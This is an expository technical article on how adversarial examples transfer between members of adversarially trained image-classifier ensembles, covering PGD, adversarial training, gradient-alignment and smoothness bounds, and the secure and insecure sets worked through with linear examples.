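# Measuring and controlling how adversarial examples transfer between the members of an adversarially trained ensemble

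## Adversarial examples, ensembles and the aim of limiting transfer

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed, within a small allowed distance, so that a neural network misclassifies it. In images, the change is usually too faint for a person to notice, so a network may label a photograph a dog when it still plainly shows a cat. An ensemble uses a fixed rule to combine the outputs of several networks, called its members, into one prediction. Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an input made to fool one network also fools another that was not used to make it. An ensemble whose members all fail on the same inputs is hardly safer than one of them alone. Researchers have therefore tried to train the members so that fewer adversarial examples transfer between them, which requires a way to measure how many do.

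### The budget and the attacks

The usual definition appears in Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Let g be a classifier that gives each class a score, and x an image that g correctly puts in class c. Then z is an adversarial example for g at x if z is a valid image and

$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq c, \qquad d(x,z) \le \epsilon .$$

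The number ε is the perturbation budget. The distance d is usually the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. The points within the budget form a "ball" around x. With the ℓ∞ distance, this ball is a cube, because each pixel value can rise or fall by up to ε independently of the others.

Much of the evidence on ensembles comes from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and the customary budget is 8 of those units (about 3% of the range), written 8/255 when the values are rescaled to between 0 and 1. Budgets vary by dataset and sometimes by paper. For CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of photographs in a hundred classes, RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, uses 8/255. *Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting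 Adversarial Robustness* (Bui, Le and colleagues, 2021) uses 0.01, or roughly 2.5/255, to attack its CIFAR-100 ensembles, so its results on that dataset cannot be compared with the leaderboard's.

The standard search for an adversarial example is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used both to attack networks and to train them. It runs as follows:

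1. Start at a random point in the ball around the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the network's loss with respect to the pixels. Its sign tells, for each pixel value, whether the loss rises when the value goes up or when it goes down.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull any value that has left the ball back to its edge. This is the "projection".
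5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, θ for the network's weights and y for the true label:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big).$$

Measured robust accuracy depends on the number of attack steps. Mądry and colleagues used PGD steps of 2 units within a budget of 8. Their best CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, which fell to 56.1% against a single large step, 50.0% against 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% against 20. Robust accuracy is therefore always specific to the attack used, and a better attack can only lower it.

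PGD can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the network's robustness, such as a poorly chosen step size or a loss whose gradient vanishes when the network is very confident. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein proposed as a minimal test for every new defence, runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as safe only if all of them fail. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. FAB searches for the smallest change that alters the predicted class, and Square Attack tries out changes without using gradients.

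### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the main defence that has survived such tests. Mądry and colleagues write it as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximization is the attack, which finds the change δ that most increases the current network's loss. The outer minimization is ordinary training on the attacked images. In practice, one runs PGD against the current network, updates the weights on the resulting images with their true labels, and moves on to the next batch. By Danskin's theorem, this update moves the weights in a direction that lowers the adversarial loss if the attack has found the true maximum and the loss is smooth. Neither condition quite holds for a neural network, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in the reported experiments.

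Adversarial training with 7 steps of PGD per batch takes roughly eight times the computation of ordinary training. It can also fail on small networks. Some of those that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD predicted one class for every input, though the same networks learned well from clean images. Adversarial training also reduces clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found that the CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench were, on average, 7.6 percentage points less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks of the same or a closely related architecture. The 98 models listed at 8/255 averaged 87.5% accuracy on clean images and 53.4% under AutoAttack; the most robust of them reached 93.6% and 75.28%.

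The protection also covers only the kind of change that the budget describes. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) rotated handwritten digits by 20 degrees and then attacked them. A network that Mądry and colleagues had trained classified only 65% of these digits correctly, although its error rate was below 5% on digits that were rotated but not attacked.

### Combining the members

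Suppose that N members each give a probability to every class. The commonest rule averages these probabilities,

$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(y\mid x),$$

and predicts the class with the highest average. A designer may instead average the logits, the raw scores that a network computes before a final function, the softmax, turns them into probabilities. Or each member may cast one vote for its top class.

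The rules can disagree about the same outputs. Suppose three members classify a picture of a cat as either "cat" or "dog". Two give "cat" 75%, and the third, which the attack has fooled, gives it 5%. The majority vote is "cat", two to one. The average probability of "cat" is 52%, barely enough for the right answer. Averaging the logits gives "cat" only 44%, so the answer is "dog", because logits stretch the scale near 0 and 1 and so give extreme confidence more weight. If the two members that weren't fooled drop to 60%, the average probability falls to 42%, and only the vote is still correct.

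A count of votes has no useful gradient, so PGD aimed directly at the count fails, and the ensemble may look robust only because of that failure. This is called gradient masking, where gradients become uninformative and weak attacks fail although adversarial examples exist. Apparent robustness of this kind is not a reason to prefer voting. Averaging probabilities may cause a milder form of the problem, because the softmax inside a very confident member can flatten its gradient. *Strength in Numbers* (Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) tested this by removing the softmax from a four-member ensemble and averaging logits with the same weights. Accuracy under the strongest attack fell from 49.7% to 48.7%, and clean accuracy from 87.6% to 86.4%, so masking by the softmax explains little of that ensemble's robustness.

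Why should it help if members fail on different inputs? Under either kind of averaging, the ensemble is right wherever every member is right. An attacker therefore needs a point in the ball where at least one member fails, and where its error outweighs whatever the others still get right. If the members fail in the same part of the ball, one point there defeats them all. If they fail in separate parts, some member is right at every point and can pull the average back, provided that it is confident enough. (Bui and colleagues make this precise with secure and insecure sets, the points in the ball that a member classifies correctly and incorrectly.)

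The four-member ensemble just mentioned illustrates how much errors can cancel. When Grefenstette and colleagues attacked each member by itself, the members' accuracy ranged from 23.7% to 43.9%. When they attacked the ensemble as a whole, its accuracy was 49.7%, higher than that of its best member. On clean images, the individual members' accuracy ranged from 49.0% to 79.1%, and the ensemble's was 87.6%. Grefenstette and colleagues suggest that members are more confident on the images where they are robust, and so carry more weight there, but they did not test this.

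A robust ensemble needs more than members that fail differently. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Bui and colleagues, attacks transferred most readily between the members of the most robust two-member ensemble. Those members withstood direct attacks much better than the members trained by rival methods, which outweighed the easier transfer. Bui and colleagues suggest that an ensemble can be secure against an attacker who knows its weights only if each member is robust. The ensemble of Grefenstette and colleagues had rather weak members, which gives reason for caution about that rule. Individual robustness clearly helps, but it is less clear how much of it an ensemble needs.

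### Two procedures with one name

"Ensemble adversarial training" can mean two different things. Tramèr and colleagues, who introduced the term, used it for a method that produces a single network. They worked on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, where training against many-step attacks took a lot of computation, so people trained against one-step attacks instead. Tramèr and colleagues found that a network trained this way can lower its training loss without becoming robust. The loss surface becomes sharply curved around the training images, so the single gradient used by the attack points in a poor direction and the attack becomes weak.

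Their measurements, at a budget of 16/256, support this. A network trained in this way misclassified 26.6% of test images under a direct one-step attack. The error rose to 36.3% when they made the same kind of attack on a different, undefended network and transferred it, and to 64.8% when they added a small random step before the direct attack.

Their remedy was to generate some of the adversarial training examples on other networks, already trained and frozen, whose gradients the new network could not distort. Each batch drew its adversarial examples either from the network in training or from one of the frozen ones. The frozen networks only supply examples and are not deployed. With three frozen networks, the worst error under attacks transferred from networks not used in training fell from 40.8% to 33.4%, while the error on clean images rose from 22.0% to 24.2%. When the attacker had access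 to the weights, many-step attacks and one-step attacks with a random start did about as much damage as before.

Grefenstette and colleagues explicitly distinguish their method from that of Tramèr and colleagues. They ran the attack on the averaged output of all members, updated all members on the result, and used all of them for prediction. For comparison, they also adversarially trained two networks separately and averaged them only at test time. After 500 steps of PGD on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 52% for the pair trained together and 47% for the pair trained separately. A single wider network with about as many weights as the pair also reached 47%, and one ordinary-sized network reached 44%. So, at least for two members on this dataset, the benefit came from joint training rather than from extra size or averaging alone.

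Later work on ensembles, such as *Learning from Peers* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025), mostly follows this second usage, in which the members train and make predictions together. The sections below do the same. This usage doesn't specify which adversarial examples the members should train on. *Learning from Peers* distinguishes perturbations computed from one member's gradient from those computed from the gradient of the ensemble's output, and its baseline trains every member on the latter. Bui and colleagues train each member on its own adversarial examples and those of the other members, arguing that these cover more of the space in which the ensemble could fail.

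### Direct, transferred and ensemble attacks

The same choice arises in testing, where it yields three kinds of attack.

| Attack | Made against | Tested on | What the attacker knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | one member | the same member | that member's weights |
| Transferred | one member | another member | the first member's weights, not the second's |
| Ensemble | the combined output | the whole ensemble | all the weights and the combining rule |

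A direct attack is normally a stronger test of a single member than examples transferred from another network. Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained two copies of their CIFAR-10 network on the same data, starting from different random weights. With 7 steps of PGD, a direct attack reduced one copy's accuracy from 87.3% to 50.0%, while examples made on the other copy reduced it to 64.2%. The drop from the transferred examples was about three fifths as large. Examples made on a copy without adversarial training reduced accuracy only to 86.0%. If transferred examples do more harm than direct ones, as in the one-step experiments of Tramèr and colleagues, the likely cause is gradient masking in the target.

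Transfer between members differs from transfer from an outside model. Tramèr and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one who has everything, including the weights and the random choices made in training. Their black-box attacker knows the architecture and the training procedure but not the weights, so the attacker trains a substitute network and tries adversarial examples made on it against the target. A stronger version can also query the target and see its outputs. These are all realistic threats. An attacker who has the weights of one member but not another is much less realistic, because the members normally run together in one system. Attacks transferred between members are therefore useful mainly for diagnosing whether the members fail together, and a claim that the ensemble is robust has to be based on attacks on the ensemble as a whole.

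Building or evaluating such an ensemble starts with measuring transfer between the members, alongside each member's accuracy under direct attack, because a member that is fooled by its own adversarial examples can still do well on those made against other members. The builder then chooses a training method, which determines whether the members learn to classify one another's adversarial examples correctly or to be uncertain about them. The builder then decides whether the ensemble should also flag suspected attacks. Bui and colleagues, for example, use one setting of their method for robust accuracy and another for detection. The last step is to test the finished system against an attacker who knows how it combines its members and how it flags attacks.

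## Why an input that fools one network often fools another

Two networks trained from different random starting weights end up with different final weights, but they make many of the same mistakes under attack. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, separately trained two ensembles on CIFAR-10, each with five small convolutional networks of the same architecture. Adversarial examples made on one ensemble, with a perturbation budget of 0.03 (about 8/255), cut the other's accuracy from 85.1% to 9.0%.

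Researchers have offered several overlapping explanations. The two networks' losses may rise in the same direction. The networks may rely on the same fragile patterns in the data, or the sets of changes that fool them may intersect. Or the networks may compute nearly the same function. How these ideas relate is easiest to see in a linear model.

### A linear example

Suppose a model gives the score w·x to an image x of four pixel values, and a positive score means the right class. The gradient of the score with respect to x is w at every point. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε lowers the score the most by moving each pixel value by ε against the sign of its weight.

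If a first model has weights w₁ = (1, 1, 1, 1), the step −ε·sign(w₁) lowers its score by 4ε. The effect of the same step on a second model depends on how that model's weights w₂ compare with w₁. One measure of their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. An ensemble attack follows the gradient of the two models' average score instead of the first model's score alone.

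| Second model's weights | Cosine with w₁ | Fall in its score under the attack on model 1 | Fall in each score under the ensemble attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 | 4ε | 4ε |
| (1, 1, 1, −1) | 0.5 | 2ε | 3ε |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 2ε |
| (−1, −1, −1, −1) | −1 | −4ε (a rise) | 0 |

With w₂ = (1, 1, −1, −1), the gradients are orthogonal, so the attack on model 1 does not change model 2's score. But the joint step −ε·(1, 1, 0, 0) still lowers both scores by 2ε, half of what a direct attack achieves. No step within the budget can lower both scores by more than this, because a step δ lowers them by a total of −2(δ₁ + δ₂), which is at most 4ε.

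Suppose both scores start at ε. The attack on model 1 lowers its score to −3ε and leaves model 2's at ε, so we would measure no transfer. But the joint step lowers both scores to −ε, which makes both models wrong. If the ensemble averages the scores, the lack of transfer doesn't help here, because the attack on model 1 alone also lowers the average to −ε.

Orthogonality can protect even less than this. If w₁ = (1, 1, 0, 0) and w₂ = (0, 0, 1, 1), the two models depend on different pixels, and an attack computed on one has no effect on the other. But the single step −ε·(1, 1, 1, 1) does as much damage to each model, 2ε, as a direct attack on that model alone, because an ℓ∞ budget limits the change to each pixel separately. A joint attack loses strength only at pixels where the two models' weights have opposite signs.

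A sign step can transfer even when the cosine between the two models' gradients is 0. With weights w₁ = (1, 1, 1, 3) and w₂ = (1, 1, 1, −1), the gradients are orthogonal, but the step −ε·sign(w₁) still lowers the second model's score by 2ε, half as much as a direct attack on that model would. This is possible because the cosine depends on the sizes of the weights, which the sign step discards.

### Aligned gradients

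The cosine determines transfer exactly when the budget limits the ℓ2 distance, the ordinary straight-line distance between two images. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, prove this for linear models. A Rashomon set is the collection of all models whose performance comes within a small tolerance of the best one. Let ŵ be the weights of the best model, y the true label (1 or −1) and φ a loss that falls as the margin y·wᵀx grows. An ℓ2 attack on the best model moves each input by −εy·ŵ/‖ŵ‖. Putting that step into the margin of any other model w gives its loss on the n attacked inputs:

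$$\hat L_{S'}(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi\big(y_i\,w^\top x_i - \epsilon\,\|w\|_2\cos(w,\hat w)\big).$$

The attack reduces a model's margin by the same amount on every input, and that amount is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the model's weights and the attacked model's weights. With the exponential loss and weights of length 1, the attack multiplies a model's loss by exp(ε·cos(w, ŵ)). At ε = 1, this factor is 2.72 for the attacked model, 1.65 for a model at 60 degrees to it, and 1 for a model at a right angle to it.

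Hsu and colleagues add that, of two models, the one at the larger angle always has the lower loss once the attack budget is large enough. The required budget depends on the clean margins and could exceed any that matters in practice. They also point out that some differences from the best model do not help, such as shifting the decision boundary parallel to itself, which leaves the angle at zero. The theorem covers only an attack on one model. An ℓ2 step halfway between two orthogonal weight vectors of equal length still does 71% (1/√2) as much damage to each model as a direct attack of the same size.

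The gradient of a network's loss at an image approximates how small changes to the image affect the loss. Kariyappa and Qureshi argue that if two networks' gradients align, a change that raises one network's loss will probably raise the other's. They tested this by training an ensemble with a penalty on high cosine similarity between its members' gradients. They then attacked it with examples made on a separately trained ordinary ensemble, using an iterative attack with momentum. At a budget of 0.03, accuracy was 35.0% with the penalty and 9.0% without it. At 0.09, the penalty made almost no difference (7.5% with it and 7.4% without). Clean accuracy fell from 85.1% to 82.4% with the penalty.

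The result at the larger budget may occur because an attack that strong defeats almost any undefended network, whatever its gradients. It is also consistent with the explanation being local, since the gradient at the clean image is a poor guide to points far from it.

### Why low gradient similarity is not enough

*TRS* (2021) makes this limitation precise by adding a second quantity, smoothness. A network's loss ℓ is β-smooth if its gradient changes by at most β for each unit of distance:

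$$\|\nabla_x \ell(x_1,y)-\nabla_x \ell(x_2,y)\|_2 \le \beta\,\|x_1-x_2\|_2 .$$

When β is small, the gradient at an image still describes the loss some distance away, but when β is large, two gradients that are orthogonal at the image may align a short step away.

Two networks' decision boundaries can stay close together even if their gradients are orthogonal almost everywhere. For example, the boundaries could be two fine staircases that climb the same diagonal, with one running level wherever the other rises. They would be perpendicular at nearly every point but never far apart, so a perturbation that crosses one by more than the height of a stair would cross the other too.

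*TRS* bounds the probability, over the data, that two networks F and G both classify an image correctly and both misclassify the version that an attacker made against F. The bounds assume that both losses are β-smooth and that the attack has an ℓ2 budget ε. The upper bound also assumes that no loss gradient is longer than B:

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \le \frac{\xi_F+\xi_G}{\ell_{\min}-\epsilon B\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{1+\overline{S}}{2}}\right)-\beta\epsilon^2}.$$

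Here ξ is a network's average loss on clean images, and ℓ_min is the smallest loss that either network gives to any wrong label on any clean image. S̄ is the largest cosine between the two loss gradients at any input. The bound holds only when the denominator is positive. The square root is the cosine of half the angle between the gradients, which is the largest component a single direction can have along both. For orthogonal gradients, the square root is 0.71, the same share of the damage that the joint ℓ2 step kept in the linear case.

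As an invented example, let both average losses be 0.05, ℓ_min be 4 and εB be 1. If the networks are smooth, with βε² = 0.2, the bound is 5.6% for fully aligned gradients and 4.8% for orthogonal ones. If βε² is 1.8, these bounds rise to 50% and 20%. When βε² is above about 2.3, the bound gives no guarantee, even for orthogonal gradients.

The lower bound uses the smallest cosine between the gradients, S̲. It further assumes that the attack fools F on at least a share 1 − α of the images. With r for each network's error rate on clean images, it reads

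$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \ge (1-\alpha)-(r_F+r_G)-\frac{\epsilon(1+\alpha)-c_F(1-\alpha)}{\epsilon-c_G}-\frac{\epsilon(1-\alpha)}{\epsilon-c_G}\sqrt{2-2\underline{S}} .$$

The constant c_F is the shortest step along F's gradient that could fool F on any image, and c_G is the longest step that might be needed to fool G on any image. Both include an allowance of βε²/2 for curvature. When the gradients are more similar, the last term is smaller and the bound guarantees more transfer. Smoother networks have a smaller curvature allowance, which also tightens the bound.

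Both formulas are more reliable for predicting whether transfer rises or falls than for predicting by how much. If a network confidently misclassifies even one clean image, ℓ_min is close to zero and the upper bound no longer applies. The ℓ_min of 4 used above would require that neither network ever gives a wrong label more than 1.8% probability.

The lower bound is weak even in the easiest case. If G is the same network as F and the attack always succeeds, every example made on a correctly classified image transfers. The last term vanishes, but c_F cannot exceed c_G, so the first fraction is at least 1 and the bound is zero or less. Finally, many image networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. The gradients of these networks jump where a unit switches on, so strictly no finite β exists for them.

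Experiments in *TRS* support the argument about smoothness more directly. Some of them attack ensembles trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. An ensemble trained only for low gradient similarity kept 66.2% accuracy under a single large gradient step but 0.0% under 50 steps of PGD. An ensemble trained for both low similarity and smoothness kept 95.6% and 93.0%, respectively. A sharply curved loss would produce a drop like the first ensemble's, as in the one-step training that Tramèr and colleagues examined.

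These figures are accuracies of whole ensembles, so the improvement could come from less transfer between members or from members that are each harder to fool. Smoothness probably also made each member harder to fool. *TRS* reports that transfer between members remained high with Kariyappa and Qureshi's method, which also penalises high cosines but does nothing about smoothness.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, reports a result that seems at first to contradict all this. Lowering the Lipschitz constant, which caps how fast a network's output can change with its input, made single networks more robust but increased the transfer of adversarial examples between them. His training method, LOTOS, counters the increase by making corresponding layers of different members act on different directions.

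The two findings are compatible because a Lipschitz constant limits the slope of the output, while β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes, though training that reduces one often reduces the other. More importantly, smoothness increases the effect of gradient similarity on transfer. If two smooth networks have similar gradients, an attack that works on one will tend to work on the other throughout the ball, whereas orthogonal gradients will tend to stay orthogonal there. Smoothing the members without also making their gradients less similar could therefore increase transfer.

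### Shared features and shared directions

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks trained from different random weights have aligned gradients because of the data they are trained on. They define a useful feature as any function of the image that correlates with the label. A useful feature is robust if the correlation survives the worst change within the budget, and non-robust otherwise. Ordinary training rewards both kinds equally because both improve clean accuracy.

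Their main experiment ran as follows:

1. Take an ordinary network and a training image, say of a cat.
2. Change the image within a small budget until the network classifies it as some other class, say a dog.
3. Label the changed image "dog", although to a person it still shows a cat.
4. Do this for the whole training set and train a new network on nothing but these images and labels.
5. Test the new network on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

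The new network classified ordinary test images far better than chance. The small changes must therefore have contained patterns that predict "dog" in natural images and that a second network could learn. Two networks trained on the same task are both likely to learn such patterns, and an attack that reverses a pattern they share misleads both. Ilyas and colleagues also compared several architectures and found that those that learned most from the relabelled images were the most vulnerable to examples transferred from the original network.

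In the linear example, each pixel can stand for one feature. The models (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1, −1) have the same weights on the first two features and opposite weights on the last two, and the joint step changes only the first two.

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues looked for many mutually orthogonal changes to an input that each fool the same network. They found that such changes span a space of about 25 dimensions, and that two networks share a good part of it. The more dimensions each network's space has, the more likely the two spaces are to intersect.

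A short calculation links this to the gradient. If a change must raise the loss by γ to fool the network, and the gradient g is roughly constant, then the number k of orthogonal changes of ℓ2 length ε that succeed is at most

$$k \le \left(\frac{\epsilon\,\|g\|_2}{\gamma}\right)^2 .$$

Suppose a model has weights w₁ = (1, 1, 1, 1), whose length is 2, and an attack must lower its score by ε. Then k is 4, and one such set consists of four changes that each lower a different pixel by ε. Two of these changes also fool a model with weights (1, 1, −1, −1) and the same margin, and three fool one with weights (1, 1, 1, −1) and that margin. If the attack must lower the first model's score by 2ε, only one direction is left. A network with larger margins thus has fewer adversarial directions that could also fool another network.

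Kariyappa and Qureshi started from this picture and wanted to shrink the overlap between members. The available ways to measure the overlap's dimension were too slow for training or had no usable gradient, so they used the cosine between loss gradients as a proxy. The linear example is a reason for some caution about this proxy, because a cosine of 0 still left half the directions in common.

### Accurate models resemble one another

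Transfer doesn't depend on gradients at all if the models agree closely enough. Hsu and colleagues state the relation for any two classifiers f and f̂ and any set S′ of attacked inputs:

$$|\,\mathrm{err}_{S'}(f)-\mathrm{err}_{S'}(\hat f)\,| \le \Pr_{S'}\big(f(x')\neq \hat f(x')\big).$$

If an attack fools f̂ on 90% of the inputs and f disagrees with f̂ on only 20% of the inputs, then f is wrong on at least 70%. To resist a transferred attack, f must disagree with f̂, but disagreeing is not enough, because with more than two classes the models can give different wrong answers.

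*TRS* uses a similar argument to explain why accurate classifiers should share adversarial examples. Two classifiers with error rates of at most r disagree on at most a fraction 2r of clean inputs. Let ρ be the total variation distance between clean and attacked inputs, which is the largest difference in how often the two kinds fall into any one set. The classifiers then disagree on at most a fraction 2r + ρ of attacked inputs. If there are two classes, r is 5% and ρ is 10%, an attack that fools one classifier on 95% of inputs must fool the other on at least 75%.

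The theorem gives a reason for transfer only where attacked inputs are statistically close to clean ones, meaning that ρ is small. ρ can be large even though attacked images look natural to people. If a test flags 80% of attacked images and 10% of clean ones, ρ is at least 70%, and the guarantee drops from 75% to 15%.

Hsu and colleagues tested how disagreement between models relates to transfer, using sparse decision trees, which have no gradients. For each of six tabular datasets, such as loan applications, they generated roughly 100,000 to 1.5 million trees that were nearly as good as the best one. They attacked the best tree and tried the resulting examples on the others. Trees that disagreed more with the best tree on clean data resisted more of the transferred examples. The rank correlation was positive on all six datasets and above 0.7 on four.

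The relation was weaker on the other two datasets, and some trees that never disagreed with the best tree on clean data still resisted the attack. This is consistent with the inequality, which concerns disagreement on the attacked inputs. Disagreement on clean data is only a convenient substitute, and it may be a worse one for image networks, since accurate networks agree on nearly all clean images.

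Similar errors also limit how much adding members helps. Hsu and colleagues bound the failure rate of a majority vote in terms of the correlation between the members' errors on attacked inputs. If an attack fools each member 30% of the time, then for a very large ensemble the bound approaches 61% at a correlation of 0.3, and 21% at 0.05. The actual failure rate may be lower. The bound also assumes that the attack fools each member less than half the time, but an attack on the whole ensemble may well fool them more often than that.

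### Which differences between members should matter

The easiest way to make ensemble members differ is to start each from new random weights. If transfer comes from features in the data, or from accurate models resembling one another, this should help little. The fall from 85.1% to 9.0% between separately trained ensembles is consistent with that. Explaining transfer by gradient alignment alone implies nothing about random weights, because alignment describes the trained networks and not how they came about.

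Mixing architectures in an ensemble should reduce transfer to the extent that they learn different features from the same images. The comparison by Ilyas and colleagues supports this, since the architectures that had trouble learning the first network's fragile features were also less vulnerable to its adversarial examples. A builder should still check the result, because adversarial examples often transfer between quite different kinds of model.

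Training two networks on different images should matter less if the images come from the same source, because they contain the same predictive patterns. Hsu and colleagues found some evidence for this in 2026. When they altered up to 6% of the training records, more than 80% of the near-optimal trees stayed near-optimal under a slightly wider tolerance. A small change to the data therefore leaves most of the same models available and doesn't push training towards a different one. Shared data makes similar models likely but doesn't guarantee them. In the main experiment, some pairs of trees shared far fewer adversarial examples than others, even with identical data and nearly equal accuracy.

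Giving members different parts of the input is a stronger intervention, but the linear example shows its weakness. Members that look at separate pixels may share no adversarial examples, but an attacker can still alter all the pixels at once.

Diverse members may also help an attacker. According to Hsu and colleagues, Yao and colleagues (2025) found that adversarial examples made on a more diverse set of networks transfer better to other networks. This fits the idea that networks share features. A change that fools many dissimilar networks has to exploit something they have in common, and another network probably uses it too.

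The explanations predict different effects of adversarial training. Larger margins leave fewer adversarial directions, so the members should have fewer in common. But if adversarial training removes the fragile features, the members must all rely on the robust ones, and an input that still fools one member should be more likely to fool the rest. Both can be true, because fewer attacks could succeed while a larger share of the successful ones transfer.

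Three findings are consistent with this explanation. Mądry and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network was far more vulnerable to examples from a second adversarially trained copy than to those from an ordinary network, which relies on different features. Bui and colleagues saw examples transfer easily within their most robust pair, and Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny found that transfer increased with lower Lipschitz constants. Training every member adversarially in the same way therefore probably makes each one harder to fool but also makes their remaining errors more alike.

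## Secure and insecure sets and what they imply for the ensemble

Whether an ensemble benefits from several members depends on where in the ball around an image each of them fails. Bui and colleagues describe this with two sets for each member. For a network f, an image x with true label y and a budget ε, they are

$$\mathcal{B}_{\text{secure}}(x,y,f,\epsilon)=\{x'\in\mathcal{B}(x,\epsilon):\arg\max_k f_k(x')=y\},$$

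$$\mathcal{B}_{\text{insecure}}(x,y,f,\epsilon)=\{x'\in\mathcal{B}(x,\epsilon):\arg\max_k f_k(x')\neq y\}.$$

Every point in the ball belongs to exactly one of the two sets. A network is robust at x if its insecure set there is empty. The definition uses the true label, so if the network misclassifies the clean image, x itself lies in the insecure set. Jonas and Evans (2020), in *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles*, instead compare the network's prediction on the changed image with its prediction on the clean one. The two conventions agree only when the network classifies the clean image correctly.

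### Four subsets for two members

With two members, every point in the ball falls into one of four subsets, labeled 11, 10, 01 and 00. The first digit is 1 if member 1 classifies the point correctly and 0 if not, and the second digit is defined the same way for member 2.

| | Member 1 right | Member 1 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Member 2 right** | S11 | S01 |
| **Member 2 wrong** | S10 | S00 |

*Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles* (Kuncheva and Whitaker, 2003) uses the same layout for ordinary test data. Its cells count test inputs, and the share that both classifiers get wrong is called the double-fault measure. Bui and colleagues' subsets divide the ball around a single image, so one image can have points in all four.

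This happens in the linear example from the previous section, where the models have weights (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1, −1) and each has a clean score of ε. The example is small enough that we can also calculate how much of the ball each subset fills.

| Point in the ball | Model 1's score | Model 2's score | Subset | Subset's share of the ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | ε | ε | S11 | 63.5% |
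| After the attack on model 1 | −3ε | ε | S01 | 16.4% |
| After the attack on model 2 | ε | −3ε | S10 | 16.4% |
| After the joint step | −ε | −ε | S00 | 3.6% |

A successful direct attack on member 1 always ends in S01 or S00, and it transfers to member 2 exactly when it ends in S00. If an attack fails to transfer, the ball may still contain an S00 that the attack missed, as happens here with the attack on member 1.

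### The lemma and its proof

Bui and colleagues' lemma is that wherever both members are right, their average is right too. Let f^en = ½f¹ + ½f², and let x′ be a point that both members classify correctly. Then for every wrong class k,

$$f^1_y(x')>f^1_k(x')\quad\text{and}\quad f^2_y(x')>f^2_k(x').$$

Adding the two inequalities and halving gives f^en_y(x′) > f^en_k(x′) for every wrong k, so the ensemble also predicts y. In terms of sets,

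$$\mathcal{B}_{\text{secure}}(f^1)\cap\mathcal{B}_{\text{secure}}(f^2)\subseteq\mathcal{B}_{\text{secure}}(f^{en}),$$

and taking complements within the ball,

$$\mathcal{B}_{\text{insecure}}(f^{en})\subseteq\mathcal{B}_{\text{insecure}}(f^1)\cup\mathcal{B}_{\text{insecure}}(f^2)=S_{10}\cup S_{01}\cup S_{00}.$$

Bui and colleagues state the lemma for images that both members classify correctly when clean, but the proof treats each point separately and never uses that condition. The proof also works for logits and for any positive weights. It uses ≥ in place of > and so overlooks ties. The lemma still holds when there are ties if every network breaks them by the same fixed order of classes. It can fail if the networks break ties at random, though exact ties are rare in practice.

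The union of the two models' insecure sets is only an upper limit on the ensemble's insecure set. In the linear example, the union fills 36.5% of the ball, while the average of the two scores is wrong on 12.5%, made up of all of S00 and parts of S10 and S01 that fill 8.9% of the ball. Each model alone is wrong on 20.1%, so averaging shrinks the insecure set, but the joint step still reaches what remains.

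### When only one member is right

The lemma guarantees nothing in S10 or S01. Suppose class 1 is the true class and the members give probabilities (0.55, 0.45) and (0.10, 0.90). Member 1 is right, but the average is (0.325, 0.675), so the ensemble is wrong.

The outcome depends on margins. Let a member's margin m be its probability for the true class minus its highest probability for any wrong class. The margins here are 0.10 and −0.80, and the ensemble's margin is their mean, −0.35. With more than two classes, the mean becomes a lower limit:

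$$m^{en}=\min_{k\neq y}\tfrac12\big[(f^1_y-f^1_k)+(f^2_y-f^2_k)\big]\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,(m^1+m^2).$$

So the ensemble is right whenever the correct member's margin in favor of the true class is larger than the other member's margin against it. The ensemble may be right even when this condition fails, if the wrong class with the highest score is different for each member.

The ensemble can therefore fail even when its members' insecure sets don't overlap. If member 1 is right at every point of the ball, S01 and S00 are empty, but the ensemble still fails if member 1's margin never exceeds 0.1 and member 2 is confidently wrong somewhere in the ball. Bui and colleagues account for this by asking for both a small S00 and correct predictions that outweigh the wrong ones in S10 and S01. Their training method includes a demoting step because a wrong member whose output is nearly uniform has a margin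 close to zero and does little harm to the ensemble's prediction.

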